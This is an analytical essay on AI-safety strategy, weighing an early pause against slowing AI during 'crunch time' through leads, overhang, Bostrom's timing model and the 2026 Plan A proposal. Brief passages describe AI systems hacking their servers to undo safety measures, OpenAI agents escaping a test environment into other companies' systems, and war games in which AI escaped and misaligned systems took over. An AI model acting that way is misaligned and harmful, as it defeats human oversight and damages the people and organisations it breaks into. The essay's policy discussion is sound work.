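# Objections to the "crunch time" view and to slowing AI late rather than early

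## What is crunch time, and why slow AI late rather than early?

In debates about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), "crunch time" is the period shortly before critical systems are deployed, when AI is already strong enough to speed up research but people can still control it. A critical system is an AI system whose deployment could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction if its aims were wrong. Many people who take that danger seriously want AI development to slow down at some point, but they disagree about when. Some want to start as soon as possible. Others hold that a month of delay during crunch time is worth far more than a month of earlier delay, so developers and governments should save any slowdown for crunch time.

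In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, called for delaying superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the proposal with five others, argued that delay gives society more time to prepare. But a target date alone does not determine whether the extra years should come before crunch time or during it.

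A pause stops some kind of AI development for a time. A slowdown, which people in 2026 often call "pacing", lowers its speed. *Deconfusing Pauses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes slowing AI to gain time for safety work from a long-term moratorium, which aims to prevent human-level AI altogether. A developer's or country's lead is how much time it is ahead of the next one. A developer can use the same lead only once. It burns its lead when it spends that time on caution, for instance by testing for months instead of building the next model, while its rivals catch up.

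The case for slowing late needs six premises:

1. Time near the end is worth more for safety than time now.
2. The willingness to slow down is limited, and so is the lead that makes it possible.
3. Slowing early uses them up.
4. Crunch time will last long enough for people to use it.
5. People will notice when it begins.
6. Developers and governments will then slow down.

The later sections test these premises. The greater value of late time is not enough by itself to justify waiting, because if patience were unlimited and leads were secure, people could slow AI both early and late.

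### Why a month near the end may be worth more

In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, Dickens (2026) summarizes the case he opposes as two claims: that AI is not catastrophically dangerous until it has passed human level, and that human-level AI will help with safety research.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote a series of posts on the subject in 2023, gave a longer list of crunch time's advantages in *Slowing AI*. He argued that by then researchers will have stronger AI models to help them and a clearer idea of what the dangerous systems will look like. Governments and developers will be more aware of the risk, and the field of AI safety will be larger. Developers will also be able to take on the "alignment tax", the extra burden of making a system's aims and conduct match what people intend, which they cannot do before the system exists. He cautioned that crunch time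 may also be crowded and chaotic, and that many of its advantages depend on whether people realise they are in it. He thought it was, roughly speaking, worth more than earlier time, but could not say how much more, even for a single goal.

Carl Shulman, a researcher known for detailed scenarios of superhuman AI, favours slowing AI late mainly because he expects change to be much faster by then. In 2024 he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that technological and economic change will accelerate enormously once AI can automate the work of improving AI. He expects the worst threats at the same stage, when an AI system might hack the servers it runs on and undo the safety measures around it. Giving developers six months or two years to align such a system, instead of two months, could make an enormous difference.

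Neither man had seen the situation he was describing when he made these arguments. Much of their case depends on a forecast that AI will become really useful for safety work before it becomes too dangerous to use.

### What slowing early would use up

Stein-Perlman judged ways of slowing AI by four variables. They are the time left until someone deploys a critical system, the length of crunch time, how careful the developers of critical systems are, and how inclined developers are to coordinate instead of racing. A slowdown can improve one of these and worsen another. His verdicts on particular scenarios in 2023 were blunt:

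| Scenario | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| All dangerous AI slows uniformly, as if by magic | Great | Dangerous AI comes later and crunch time gets longer |
| One careful leading developer slows now, alone | Bad | It loses its place at the front, and less careful developers build the critical systems |
| All leading developers slow together now | Bad | They burn their lead and cannot slow later without falling behind |
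| All leading developers slow together in crunch time | Great | Dangerous AI comes later and crunch time gets longer |
| US moratorium now | Bad | A short one brings faster progress afterwards and more rivals; under a long one, developers abroad take over the frontier |
| Strong US regulation | Good | It prevents unsafe conduct in the US, though developers elsewhere may eventually overtake |
| Strong global treaty with verification | Great | It prevents unsafe development everywhere, unless the treaty collapses |

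Timing matters in this table mostly because developers outside an agreement keep advancing. If the leading developers slow down together today, they lose ground to everyone who hasn't joined them. A strong treaty covers everyone, so it is rated "great" with no condition on timing.

Stein-Perlman wrote that buying time now largely does not trade off against buying time later, since a policy that slows dangerous AI today makes similar policies more likely in future. The two conflict when a slowdown shrinks the leading developers' lead. His example was a temporary ban on training runs larger than 10^25 FLOP, a measure of the total arithmetic used to train a model, which would hold back the leaders and let others catch up. Raising the price of computing power would slow everyone about equally and leave the leads roughly as they were. So only some early slowdowns use up the chance to slow later.

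Shulman objects to an early pause because of the same worry about leads. He did not back the open letter calling for a six-month pause on training large models, although he supported the later statement that AI poses a risk of human extinction. He argued that if only the companies worried about extinction stop work, the least worried companies gain influence, and that the same is true of countries. A pause on training alone would also let countries that stayed out keep building chip industries and server farms, which would make the later race closer.

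A moratorium is also difficult politically. It enrages people who think the danger is overblown, and Shulman thinks it gives worried people little safety. At any given level of public concern, he would rather ask for intense work on alignment and for governments able to supervise the race between companies. He also expects much more political momentum once AI has shown spectacular abilities. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, another forum post, also says that political will might change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world, but warns that serious barriers would remain even then.

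Shulman makes one large exception, saying he might think differently about a binding international agreement backed by all the great powers. His ideal is an international deal that controls the pace at the stage when AI is fully automating AI research. His second choice is a race between large blocs in which the leader is far enough ahead to spend six or twelve months on caution instead of two, and his last is a close race between companies. The exception for a binding agreement puts him close to Stein-Perlman's verdict on the global treaty, and both men's objections apply most strongly to a slowdown that some developers can opt out of.

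One objection is that willingness to pause may not run out. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, has usually thought of us as having "limited chips to spend on pausing". When another forum user asked him in 2026 why there could be only one pause, he granted that a pause today might make a future one more likely, but said it might also make one less likely if people saw nothing useful come of it. Davidson believes almost nothing useful would have come from pausing shortly after the release of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. His view of how the public would react is a guess, and a reasonable person could guess the other way.

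### What to do with the time

Among those who favor slowing AI late, Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) has given the fullest account of what people would do during a pause. She gave it in an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in October 2025.

Cotra starts from the point when AI has almost fully automated AI research at one or more leading companies. Ten or more years of progress might then take one or two years, or even six months. By default, nearly all of the new AI labour would go into improving AI further. She wants to redirect as much of it as possible to protective work, so that each generation of AI helps to manage the risks of its successor. This work includes aligning the next generation of systems, finding and patching software flaws before attackers do, preparing defences against engineered diseases, and helping people to negotiate and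 to reason together.

This makes a pause a matter of degree. If almost 100 per cent of AI labour goes into further AI progress by default, and a full stop means 0 per cent, society can choose any point in between. It might choose to advance AI a little further if the resulting systems were much better at, say, defence against disease and people could still control them.

Cotra considers the default pace unacceptable. If there were a clear warning that AI would go from automating AI research to vastly superhuman ability within 12 months, she would vote to stretch that transition to ten or twenty years. She prefers slowly "inching our way up" to stopping for ten years and then starting again, because a jump after the pause would skip the intermediate systems that people could learn from and put to work.

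Cotra says the plan depends on there being a window in which AI is very useful for safety research but not yet uncontrollable. People have to notice the window coming, and it has to last at least six months or so even without a drastic slowdown. She also says AI could gain abilities in an unlucky order, becoming superb at AI research while staying poor at everything else. The window would then pass without the help that was supposed to make it valuable. Her main fear, however, is that companies under competitive pressure will not redirect much labour.

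### How long a late pause should last

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), models the timing question mathematically. It takes a "person-affecting" view, which counts the interests of people who exist now but not those of generations who might exist later. On that view delay does serious harm, because people go on dying of age and disease while they wait for an AI that might cure them.

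He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and would have about 1,400 with it, if medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only options are launching at once and never launching, launching gives a longer expected life whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. That is true for any x below about 97 per cent.

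The more interesting case allows waiting. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate today (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), p₀ the chance of catastrophe if the launch happened now, and r the rate at which safety work shrinks that chance. The best waiting time is

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ],

or zero if that comes out negative. Waiting pays for as long as another year of safety work saves more expected life than another year of ordinary deaths costs. Suppose safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. A starting risk of 20 per cent then gives a wait of about eight months, and a starting risk of 50 per cent gives a little over nine years.

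The model favours late delay over early delay only once Bostrom splits the wait into two phases. Phase 1 runs until AI of roughly human level is ready to deploy, and safety work makes moderate progress. Phase 2 is any deliberate pause after that. Safety work speeds up at the start of Phase 2, which Bostrom calls a "safety windfall", because researchers can study the real system and use its abilities in their work. He assumes that progress is very rapid for some weeks or months, fast for perhaps a year, close to the Phase 1 rate for a few years, and very slow after that. Under these assumptions, the best pause often lasts from a few months to a few years and comes at the start of Phase 2. Bostrom's motto is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", because in many scenarios the best strategy also includes hurrying through Phase 1 to reach the windfall sooner.

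The advice to pause late and the advice to pause briefly rest on different assumptions. The advice to pause late follows from the windfall. Bostrom argues that the windfall is plausible, but he builds it into the model as an assumption, so the result isn't independent evidence that late time is worth more. The advice to pause briefly depends heavily on the person-affecting view. Someone who also counts future generations has far more to lose from extinction, and Bostrom notes that his earlier work from that standpoint found that even very long delays could in theory be best.

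He also warns that no policy follows directly from the model. He finds it relatively attractive, among ways to pause, for the leader to use up its own lead, because this needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. He adds that the current lead, whoever holds it, is a few months.

### Six months of lead, spent now or later

An illustrative calculation, using a multiplier from Davidson, shows how strong the case for waiting can look and where it is fragile. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a participant argued for pausing now so that people could work out how to steer the arrival of human-level AI. Davidson replied that a pause would be much more beneficial, "plausibly by 10x", once AI could help significantly with the relevant problems. The figure is only illustrative, because he called his view very tentative and had in mind an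 international pause, not one developer's lead.

Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its competitors. If it uses that lead to slow down now, it gets six months of safety research at today's pace. If it waits until AI makes safety research ten times as productive, the same six months yield as much as five years of research at today's pace.

This means slowing late can still be better even if a lot goes wrong. If the lead has shrunk to two months by then, the developer still gets the equivalent of twenty. If the developer has only a probability p of managing to slow down at all, the expected benefit is 60p months, which is more than the six months from slowing early whenever p is above 10 per cent. With a multiplier of two instead of ten, p has to be above 50 per cent.

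But this calculation assumes the lead lasts six calendar months at both dates. The lead might instead be a fixed amount of progress that a rival would need six months to make up at today's pace. If AI also makes the rival ten times faster, the rival closes the gap in about eighteen days. In that time, the developer can do as much safety research as it could in six months at today's pace, so it has gained nothing by waiting. For a single developer that relies on its lead for time to slow down, waiting helps only if AI speeds up safety research more than it speeds up rivals.

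## Could developers and governments slow down at the last stage?

A late slowdown would require companies to hold back when they have the most to lose by it. By crunch time AI can speed up the work of building better AI, so a company that stops may fall far behind those that keep going and never catch up. Cotra's plan to redirect AI labour towards protective work depends on companies accepting that risk. She told 80,000 Hours that it would still not be in the leading company's narrow interest to slow down alone, because a company behind it could catch up.

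### How long a lone slowdown can last

Suppose the leader is L months ahead of the next company and both normally move at the same speed. If the leader stops completely, its rival draws level after L months. If it drops to half speed instead, the rival needs 2L months, but in that time the leader does L months of work, so it has still given up only L months. At any fraction s of full speed, the rival catches up after L/(1 − s) months, and the total delay is

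(1 − s) × L/(1 − s) = L.

A company acting alone can't delay by more in total than its lead over competitors without falling behind, whether it delays all at once or a little at a time.

Cotra expects the leading few companies to be within a month of each other early in crunch time. She says that none of them seems to have much protection against competitors and that the gaps have been small in recent years. On her forecast, a leader that slows down alone gains about a month before a competitor catches up. If several companies pause together, the pause can last until the closest company still running catches up with the leader. With four companies spaced a month apart, a pause by the first three lasts three months. That falls to nine days if the lead is a fixed amount of progress and AI has made the fourth company ten times faster.

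A month is very little time for what supporters of a late slowdown want to do. In Bostrom's model, the best slowdown often lasts a few months to a few years, and Cotra would like to stretch the transition to ten or twenty years. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo said aligning superintelligence would probably take more than a year.

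Leads could widen later in crunch time. Cotra points out that when growth feeds on itself, the first company to reach a milestone keeps pulling away from the others, which would give it more room to slow down. But she also thinks a company that far ahead has a strong incentive to keep its best systems secret and use them to build better ones. A wider lead would therefore also give the company more reason not to slow down.

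### The prisoner's dilemma

The usual name for this problem is the prisoner's dilemma. Two companies would both rather slow together than race together. But each does better by racing whatever the other does, because it can win the market if the other slows and avoid losing it if the other races. So both race, even though both would prefer that they both slowed. Countries face the same choice. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, US companies and policymakers fear that slowing alone would give China the lead. A treaty doesn't remove the temptation to race, since each party can still gain by cheating. Bostrom warns that signatories might move their work into secret programmes or come into conflict over accusations of cheating.

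The severity of the dilemma depends on what people believe about the danger. A company that expects a race to kill everyone would not want to race against a rival that had stopped. It would slow down if it could be sure the others would too, but it lacks proof. Anthropic seemed to hold this position in 2026, when it wrote that it expected it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers verifiably did the same. Kokotajlo thinks the hardest people to persuade are the company heads and presidents who might end up commanding a superintelligence. He argues that almost everyone else has reason to fear the race, even if they don't believe AI could escape human control.

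The same dilemma is also an obstacle to pausing today, so it is an objection to slowing late in particular only if it gets worse as AI improves.

### Why restraint may get harder

Michael Dickens gave four reasons in July 2026 to expect that slowing down at the last stage will be hard. The first is that human-level AI would be enormously valuable, so the temptation to continue would be intense and industry lobbyists would fight a pause. Axios estimates that roughly 40 per cent of the US stock market already depends on AI.

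His second reason is that research will be easier to hide. AI that can speed up safety work can also speed up capabilities work, and it will probably be better at capabilities work, because progress there is easier to measure and AI tends to do best at measurable tasks. If one person in a garage can use the latest model to do AI research that once took a team of PhDs, inspectors will struggle to find it.

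How soon that happens depends on how much computing power the research needs. The AI Futures Project, which has drawn up a plan for a verified slowdown by the US and China, thinks the two governments could locate about 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, reports the group's estimate that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to get dangerously far ahead. He adds that algorithms and chips keep improving, and that a deal between countries that don't trust each other becomes impossible once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous system. So Dickens's garage scenario is probably not an immediate problem, but it limits how long governments can wait.

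Dickens's third reason, which applies mainly to a company pausing alone, is that people in that position are unlikely to weigh the risk rationally. Continuing might cause a catastrophe, but pausing would certainly reduce the company's profit, and another developer might cause the catastrophe anyway. Kokotajlo describes an example that fits. His group has run about 100 war games, in which participants play governments, companies and AI systems. In one, the AIs at several companies warned that they might not be able to align the next generation and recommended a pause. The players acting as chief executives told them to go faster, though they had no real company to lose.

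The last reason is that cheap, fast and endlessly copyable replacements for human workers would change society in ways nobody can foresee. Dickens thinks it is risky to wait for that upheaval and then carry out a plan made beforehand.

On the other hand, Dickens says the public already dislikes AI and will dislike it much more if it starts taking people's jobs. That anger might create enough political will to outweigh the money. He hopes it does, but he doesn't see it as a reason to put off trying for a pause now. Shulman also expects greater political momentum later.

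This hope could fail because of the order in which jobs are automated. Kokotajlo complains that AI companies are automating their own jobs first, when it would be much better for the world if they automated those last. If he is right, AI could be doing most AI research before most other workers have lost anything, and the anger would come too late.

Cotra's main fear is that the companies will never redirect much of their AI labour to safety. They say they will use AI to make AI safe, but they haven't said how much of their AI labour they will commit, and at that stage they will be under great pressure to stay ahead. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable workers might assign 100 of them to safety, which could be more than it had before but would still be only 0.1% of the total.

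Companies could sign a contract to use half their computing power for safety, so that none fell behind the others, but Cotra expects such a contract to run into big antitrust issues. A law could require the same thing, but someone would have to define safety research, and auditors would have to check each team's work. She doubts that governments have regulators with enough technical depth for this. She would rather see companies steadily raise the share used for safety as their systems improve, because large corporations are bad at changing direction suddenly.

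### Does willingness run out or grow?

People who argue for waiting treat a pause as something that can be done only once. Katja Grace, a researcher known for her surveys of AI experts, questioned this in a short 2026 argument for pausing as soon as possible. She thinks a pause now would make another one much more likely. Many people withhold support because they believe a pause is impossible, she says, and a first one would prove them wrong. It would also leave in place the means to carry out a second. She also argues that if stopping AI is the most important thing anyone will have to do, nobody should be trying it for the first time when it matters.

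Grace adds that nobody can stop at the exact moment they choose, because slowing down takes time and AI keeps advancing in the meantime. People also cannot tell how dangerous the newest models are, so if they wait until they are confident, they will start slowing down very late.

Bostrom fears the opposite effect. If a pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and become less willing to pause when it would help. Davidson's example, a pause shortly after GPT-4 that would have achieved almost nothing, is the sort of case Bostrom has in mind. He also worries that if campaigners call for a pause that never happens and no catastrophe follows, people may stop listening to those who warned of one.

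Readers of Grace's argument debated it by comparison with the Covid-19 pandemic. One thought the measures of 2020 had left people more hostile to such measures and given opponents years to organise. Others replied that lockdowns disrupted everybody's life, while hardly anyone would notice a pause in AI research, and that the rapid American vaccine programme had left a model to build on. Nobody offered data, but the comparison suggests that a first attempt can help or hurt later ones depending on what it leaves behind. A pause that produced tested inspection methods would make the next one easier even if the public were indifferent to it, whereas a pause that produced nothing useful would do the damage that Bostrom and Davidson expect.

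A company can use up its lead over rivals only once, but its willingness to slow down can rise or fall. Under a pause that also binds rivals, like the global treaty that Stein-Perlman rated "great", the only question is whether willingness lasts. Political support could decline, but no one has shown that it must.

### What companies and governments did in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. A company that will hold back only if everyone else does is behaving much as the prisoner's dilemma predicts, which is a reason not to rely on one leading developer to slow down alone.

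The US government moved faster than many people expected. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers because officials had found similar capabilities in it. Kokotajlo finds this encouraging because an administration that had opposed all AI regulation changed course quickly once it was worried.

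But these orders only stopped releases. A company can still use a suspended model internally to build the next one, which is where progress would speed up in crunch time. Cotra warns that danger can come from purely internal use. Some of Grace's readers thought that halting releases alone was no help, or even harmful, because it only slightly weakens the incentive to build stronger systems and gives outsiders much less chance to examine them. The summer's events are therefore good evidence that a government can act quickly on a visible product from a few companies at home, but weak evidence that it would stop research.

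In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and into other companies' systems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* says only that the pause was at least partial. Still, a leading company accepted a delay to some of its development while its competitors carried on, which is what defenders of waiting say will happen when the danger is plain.

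However, it did so after the harm, and a late slowdown would have to begin beforehand. OpenAI has pledged to pause development if a system reaches the "critical" risk level in its safety policy. Several outside experts told Fortune that the incident may have reached that level, but Nolan writes that, as of late July, OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had.

A week after the disclosure, on 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back joint work with other countries on ways to control the speed of automated AI development, covering both the technology and the rules. They did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune that "they don't want a pause" but want to be able to have one later, with a third party to support it.

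Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, and Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it. By one count that Mowshowitz quotes, the signatories included about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The total later reached 1,324, according to Simon Willison. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects superintelligence to be fatal, thought the wording was far too soft. He wrote that if experts disagreed this badly about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it immediately.

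The statement fits the case for slowing late, since the signatories want to prepare now and decide later. But the signatories, who would have to carry out a late slowdown, also wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress across the frontier.

### Plan A: a deal that starts in 2029

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, contains the most detailed proposal for an agreed slowdown. The group calls it Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the US and China agree to delay it until 2040.

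The two governments don't trust each other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. As Alexander explains, they take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, locate the existing ones and move almost all of them to data centres that both sides can inspect. Companies publish their research methods but keep their trained models private. Development stops for about six months in 2029 while inspectors set up the equipment, then continues at a cautious pace. It stops again in the 2030s, when AI has reached roughly the level of the best human experts, and doesn't resume until researchers have solved alignment.

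*AI 2040 Plan A* starts its slowdown in 2029 for reasons that seem mostly political. Kokotajlo says he and his coauthors wanted recommendations they could imagine a government adopting. In the scenario, a series of alarming advances has by then convinced US leaders that they are losing control. China has a reason to agree as well. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes them as expecting the US to have a significant lead by 2029, and falling behind becomes more frightening as AI gets more powerful. They don't want the slowdown to go on forever because they expect the treaty to fail eventually, as the START treaties on nuclear weapons did after thirty years. They would rather reach superintelligence under good conditions than in a chaotic race after the treaty collapses.

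Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about how the plan should begin, and now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to match it. He expects that China would take the request more seriously from a government that had already made some sacrifices, and that the benefits would start immediately. He grants that this would help China catch up slightly. He also worries about timing, because the deal in the scenario starts a year before takeoff, but his median estimate is that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028. On that forecast, a deal that begins in 2029 has an even chance of coming too late.

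*AI 2040* does not treat Plan A as likely. 80,000 Hours reports the paper's odds for Plan A, or something like it, as 5 to 20 per cent. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, gives a range of 3 to 15 per cent for the plan itself, and says that *AI 2040* puts the chance of the deal collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 per cent. His main objection is that *AI 2040* assumes the political change its policy depends on. That is a fair criticism of Plan A as a forecast, but Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen.

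The war games suggest that governments might well act eventually. In many of them, the US and China agreed to shut down AI, often after an AI system had escaped, but by then it was usually too late. About ten games began with both countries already interested in a deal like Plan A, and those went much better on average. In roughly two of those ten, though, the players restricted computing power so tightly that researchers learned little about alignment for several years. Then a new administration lifted the restrictions, AI advanced quickly to superintelligence, and misaligned systems took over.

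## How long would crunch time last, and would an early pause shorten it?

Critics of an early pause fear that it would lead to a sudden jump in AI progress, like the jumps that ended two of the war games. Chip makers and researchers keep working during a pause, so when it ends, companies can use several years of better chips and methods at once. People in the field call this stock of unused improvements an overhang. If the overhang makes AI advance in one jump, the early pause will have shortened crunch time, the period that supporters of slowing late most want to protect.

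### The argument from overhang

OpenAI once gave the risk of a compute overhang as a reason to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, its term for AI that is generally smarter than humans) soon. Its 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond* said that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one. In a passage quoted in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI said that many of its people thought it safest for AGI to come soon and then improve slowly, partly because an early arrival would leave "less of a compute overhang".

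*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability, is more likely to be slow if it starts soon. It doesn't treat early arrival as good in itself, and it grants that a long wait followed by an equally slow takeoff looks safer.

Overhang came up again in the autumn of 2023, when a group of forecasters and activists debated whether to pause AI. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose (2023) pointed out that most proposals would stop training large models but leave chip research alone. The computing power a dollar buys had doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, AI systems would run at least 16 times faster after a ten-year pause. Belrose accepted that lifting the pause slowly would help, but doubted that governments would manage this, because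 the pressure to lift the pause would grow as countries outside it caught up.

In *Pause For Thought*, his summary of the debate on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander explained that a simple six-month pause would replace six months of gradual progress with one jump. He also described slowing late, under the name "surgical pause". Developers would save the pause for just before dangerous AI, when researchers would have better models to experiment on.

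### A three-year pause in numbers

In a reply to *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a post from August 2023, one LessWrong commenter estimated how much larger training runs would be after a three-year pause. The commenter assumed that Nvidia would release three new generations of chip during the pause, each four times better than the last, so the same money would buy 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as much computing. The commenter added at least another factor of 64 for better methods, which have historically improved faster than chips, and a factor of 8 because companies would be willing to double their spending on the largest training run every year. Multiplied together, these factors make the first training run after the pause effectively about 32,800 times larger than the last one before it.

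The figure for chips is much too high. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), AI chips have historically become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year. At that rate, they would be only 2.2 times as cost-effective after three years. Belrose's doubling time gives almost the same answer.

| Improvement over three years | Reader's figures | With Epoch AI's figure for chips |
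|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar | 64 | 2.2 |
| Methods | 64 | 64 |
| Spending on the largest run | 8 | 8 |
| Combined | about 32,800 | about 1,100 |

Even 1,100-fold is a very big jump, but AI would have improved a lot in those three years without a pause. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If methods also improve fourfold a year, as the reader assumed, the combined growth is 20-fold a year, or 8,000-fold over three years. So the first models after the pause would still be well behind the models that would have existed without it. The overhang amounts to roughly two years and four months of normal progress, and the danger depends on how quickly companies make that progress once the pause ends.

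### When catching up costs time

The post the reader was answering says companies would get through an overhang slowly. A pause lowers demand for nearly everything AI progress needs. Investors put less money into chip research, new factories and supporting infrastructure, such as tools for large training runs, and fewer people enter the field. Many of these things depend on one another, so companies can't catch up on them all at once when the pause ends.

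According to the post, an overhang can do harm by shortening crunch time, but only if companies catch up in less time than crunch time would have lasted without the pause.

Suppose crunch time would have lasted two years without a pause. If companies catch up within six months after the pause, because the chips are already in data centres, people lose eighteen months of work with steadily stronger systems. Now suppose crunch time would have lasted only six months, because AI was about to speed up its own development. If catching up takes a year, because companies have to rehire people and test new methods one after another, the pause does not shorten crunch time.

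This is a problem for people who oppose an early pause because they expect the last stage to be short. If that stage would take only a year or two even without a pause, an early pause would shorten it much only if companies used up the overhang within months, which the post describes as unlikely.

It also matters whether the jump happens before or during crunch time. If a pause ends when AI is still well short of crunch time, companies may use up much of the overhang on systems that are not yet dangerous. The closer AI is to crunch time when the pause begins, the more of the jump happens during crunch time.

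The reply is weaker if governments cap only the largest training runs, the kind of pause one commenter thought realistic. Research on smaller models and sales of existing models would continue, and the commenter guessed that about 90 per cent of the overhang problem would remain. New companies could also catch up with the leaders' knowledge during the cap and be ready to race them when it ended.

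Current figures partly support this. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. The rest went to things like recommendation systems, image generators and smaller language models, so demand for chips would continue under a cap on the largest training runs. But if OpenAI and Anthropic started with a combined 20 per cent share and kept growing a third faster than the world total, they would have about 80 per cent within five years. A cap imposed then would restrict the chip makers' main customers, and investment in chips would probably fall much further than under a cap imposed now.

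Other readers of the post preferred to pause chip factories. One argued that if a large factory opens five years late, nobody can make up the lost time as quickly as with software. Such a pause would leave much less of an overhang, but Belrose thinks it is much harder politically because chips have so many other uses.

### Have other technologies jumped after a pause?

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger went through several hundred graphs of technological progress. He looked for cases where an outside event interrupted a steady trend and progress then caught up quickly because the technology's main input had kept improving. He found no good example.

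The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the war and didn't properly resume until 1963. Engines had improved a great deal in the meantime, and once drivers could get jet engines, the record rose very fast for two years. It still didn't quite reach the old trend, and soon stalled again. Optical cables fit the pattern better on a graph, but their pause came from a technical difficulty, since the next generation needed three separate changes to work together.

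Heninger suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Temporary bans tend to last or to be followed by stricter rules. For example, biologists stopped all experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, and when they resumed, they worked under strict guidelines. A ban also drives away investors and, more slowly, talented people. Makers of the input lose a customer, so the input improves more slowly. He concludes that an overhang in AI is plausible, but that nobody should treat it as the default.

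A commenter at AI Impacts replied that, unlike most technologies, AI may be limited mainly by computing power rather than by research, and computing power gets cheaper whether or not anyone pauses AI.

Readers of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, the LessWrong version of Heninger's article, proposed a counterexample. The naval treaties between the world wars limited the building of warships until 1936, while aircraft kept improving. By one reader's count, the American carrier fleet then grew about eightfold by 1945. Heninger found that the data on naval tonnage weren't accurate even to within a factor of two. He added that a navy's size mostly reflects the international situation, which in this case was a war.

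His search is some evidence against a sudden jump, but I would be wary of leaning on it.

Governments have rarely imposed a halt on a valuable technology and later lifted it, so several hundred graphs may include only a few real tests of a pause.

### Waiting builds a stock too

The same reasoning also counts against slowing late. Every year without a slowdown brings more chips and better methods, and anyone who wants to stop AI in crunch time will have to control all of them.

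Epoch AI estimates that the stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, to the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, the Nvidia chip usually used as the unit. Methods are also getting cheaper. The cost of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level.

Alexander and Belrose both argued in 2023 that better chips and training methods would make a pause harder to enforce. Alexander wrote that regulators can plausibly keep track of supercomputers, but if these improvements continue, people will eventually be able to train a cutting-edge model on a laptop. Governments would then have to restrict ordinary computers or give up. He thought a total stop might gain a few decades.

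By a rough calculation, the problem grows well before laptops matter. The 1.5 per cent of existing chips that the AI Futures Project expects inspectors to miss would equal about 300,000 H100s, three times what OpenAI had at the end of 2023. If the stock tripled twice more before a halt and inspectors still missed the same share, the hidden chips would equal 2.7 million H100s, more than the roughly 1.7 million OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Better methods would also let a secret project do more with each chip.

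Enforcement is becoming easier in one respect, because AI computing power is increasingly concentrated in a few companies. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Inspectors could cover most of the stock by visiting these five companies. But the other 29 per cent is equivalent to nearly six million H100s.

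A late halt also creates an overhang, and a more dangerous one than an early pause does. When a halt in the middle of crunch time ends, the whole jump in capabilities is from human-level AI to something far stronger, whereas at least part of the jump after an early pause may happen below the dangerous level. This is a good reason to prefer Cotra's gradual approach over a full stop, and to limit the supply of chips during any halt, as Plan A does.

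Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point to another source of overhang in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, the end of training frees a huge number of chips, which can then run many fast copies of the AI even without a pause. They also note that Altman warned of an overhang in 2023 but later pushed for far more computing hardware, which is hard to reconcile with his warning.

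### If the window lasts days or weeks

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that her plan doesn't work if AI reaches some threshold of general ability and becomes vastly superhuman within days or weeks. People probably wouldn't notice in time. She guesses that the transition to vastly superhuman AI might take about 12 months by default. Stretching that tenfold, as she wants, would give people a decade, but a two-week transition stretched as much would give them only 20 weeks, less than the six months her plan needs.

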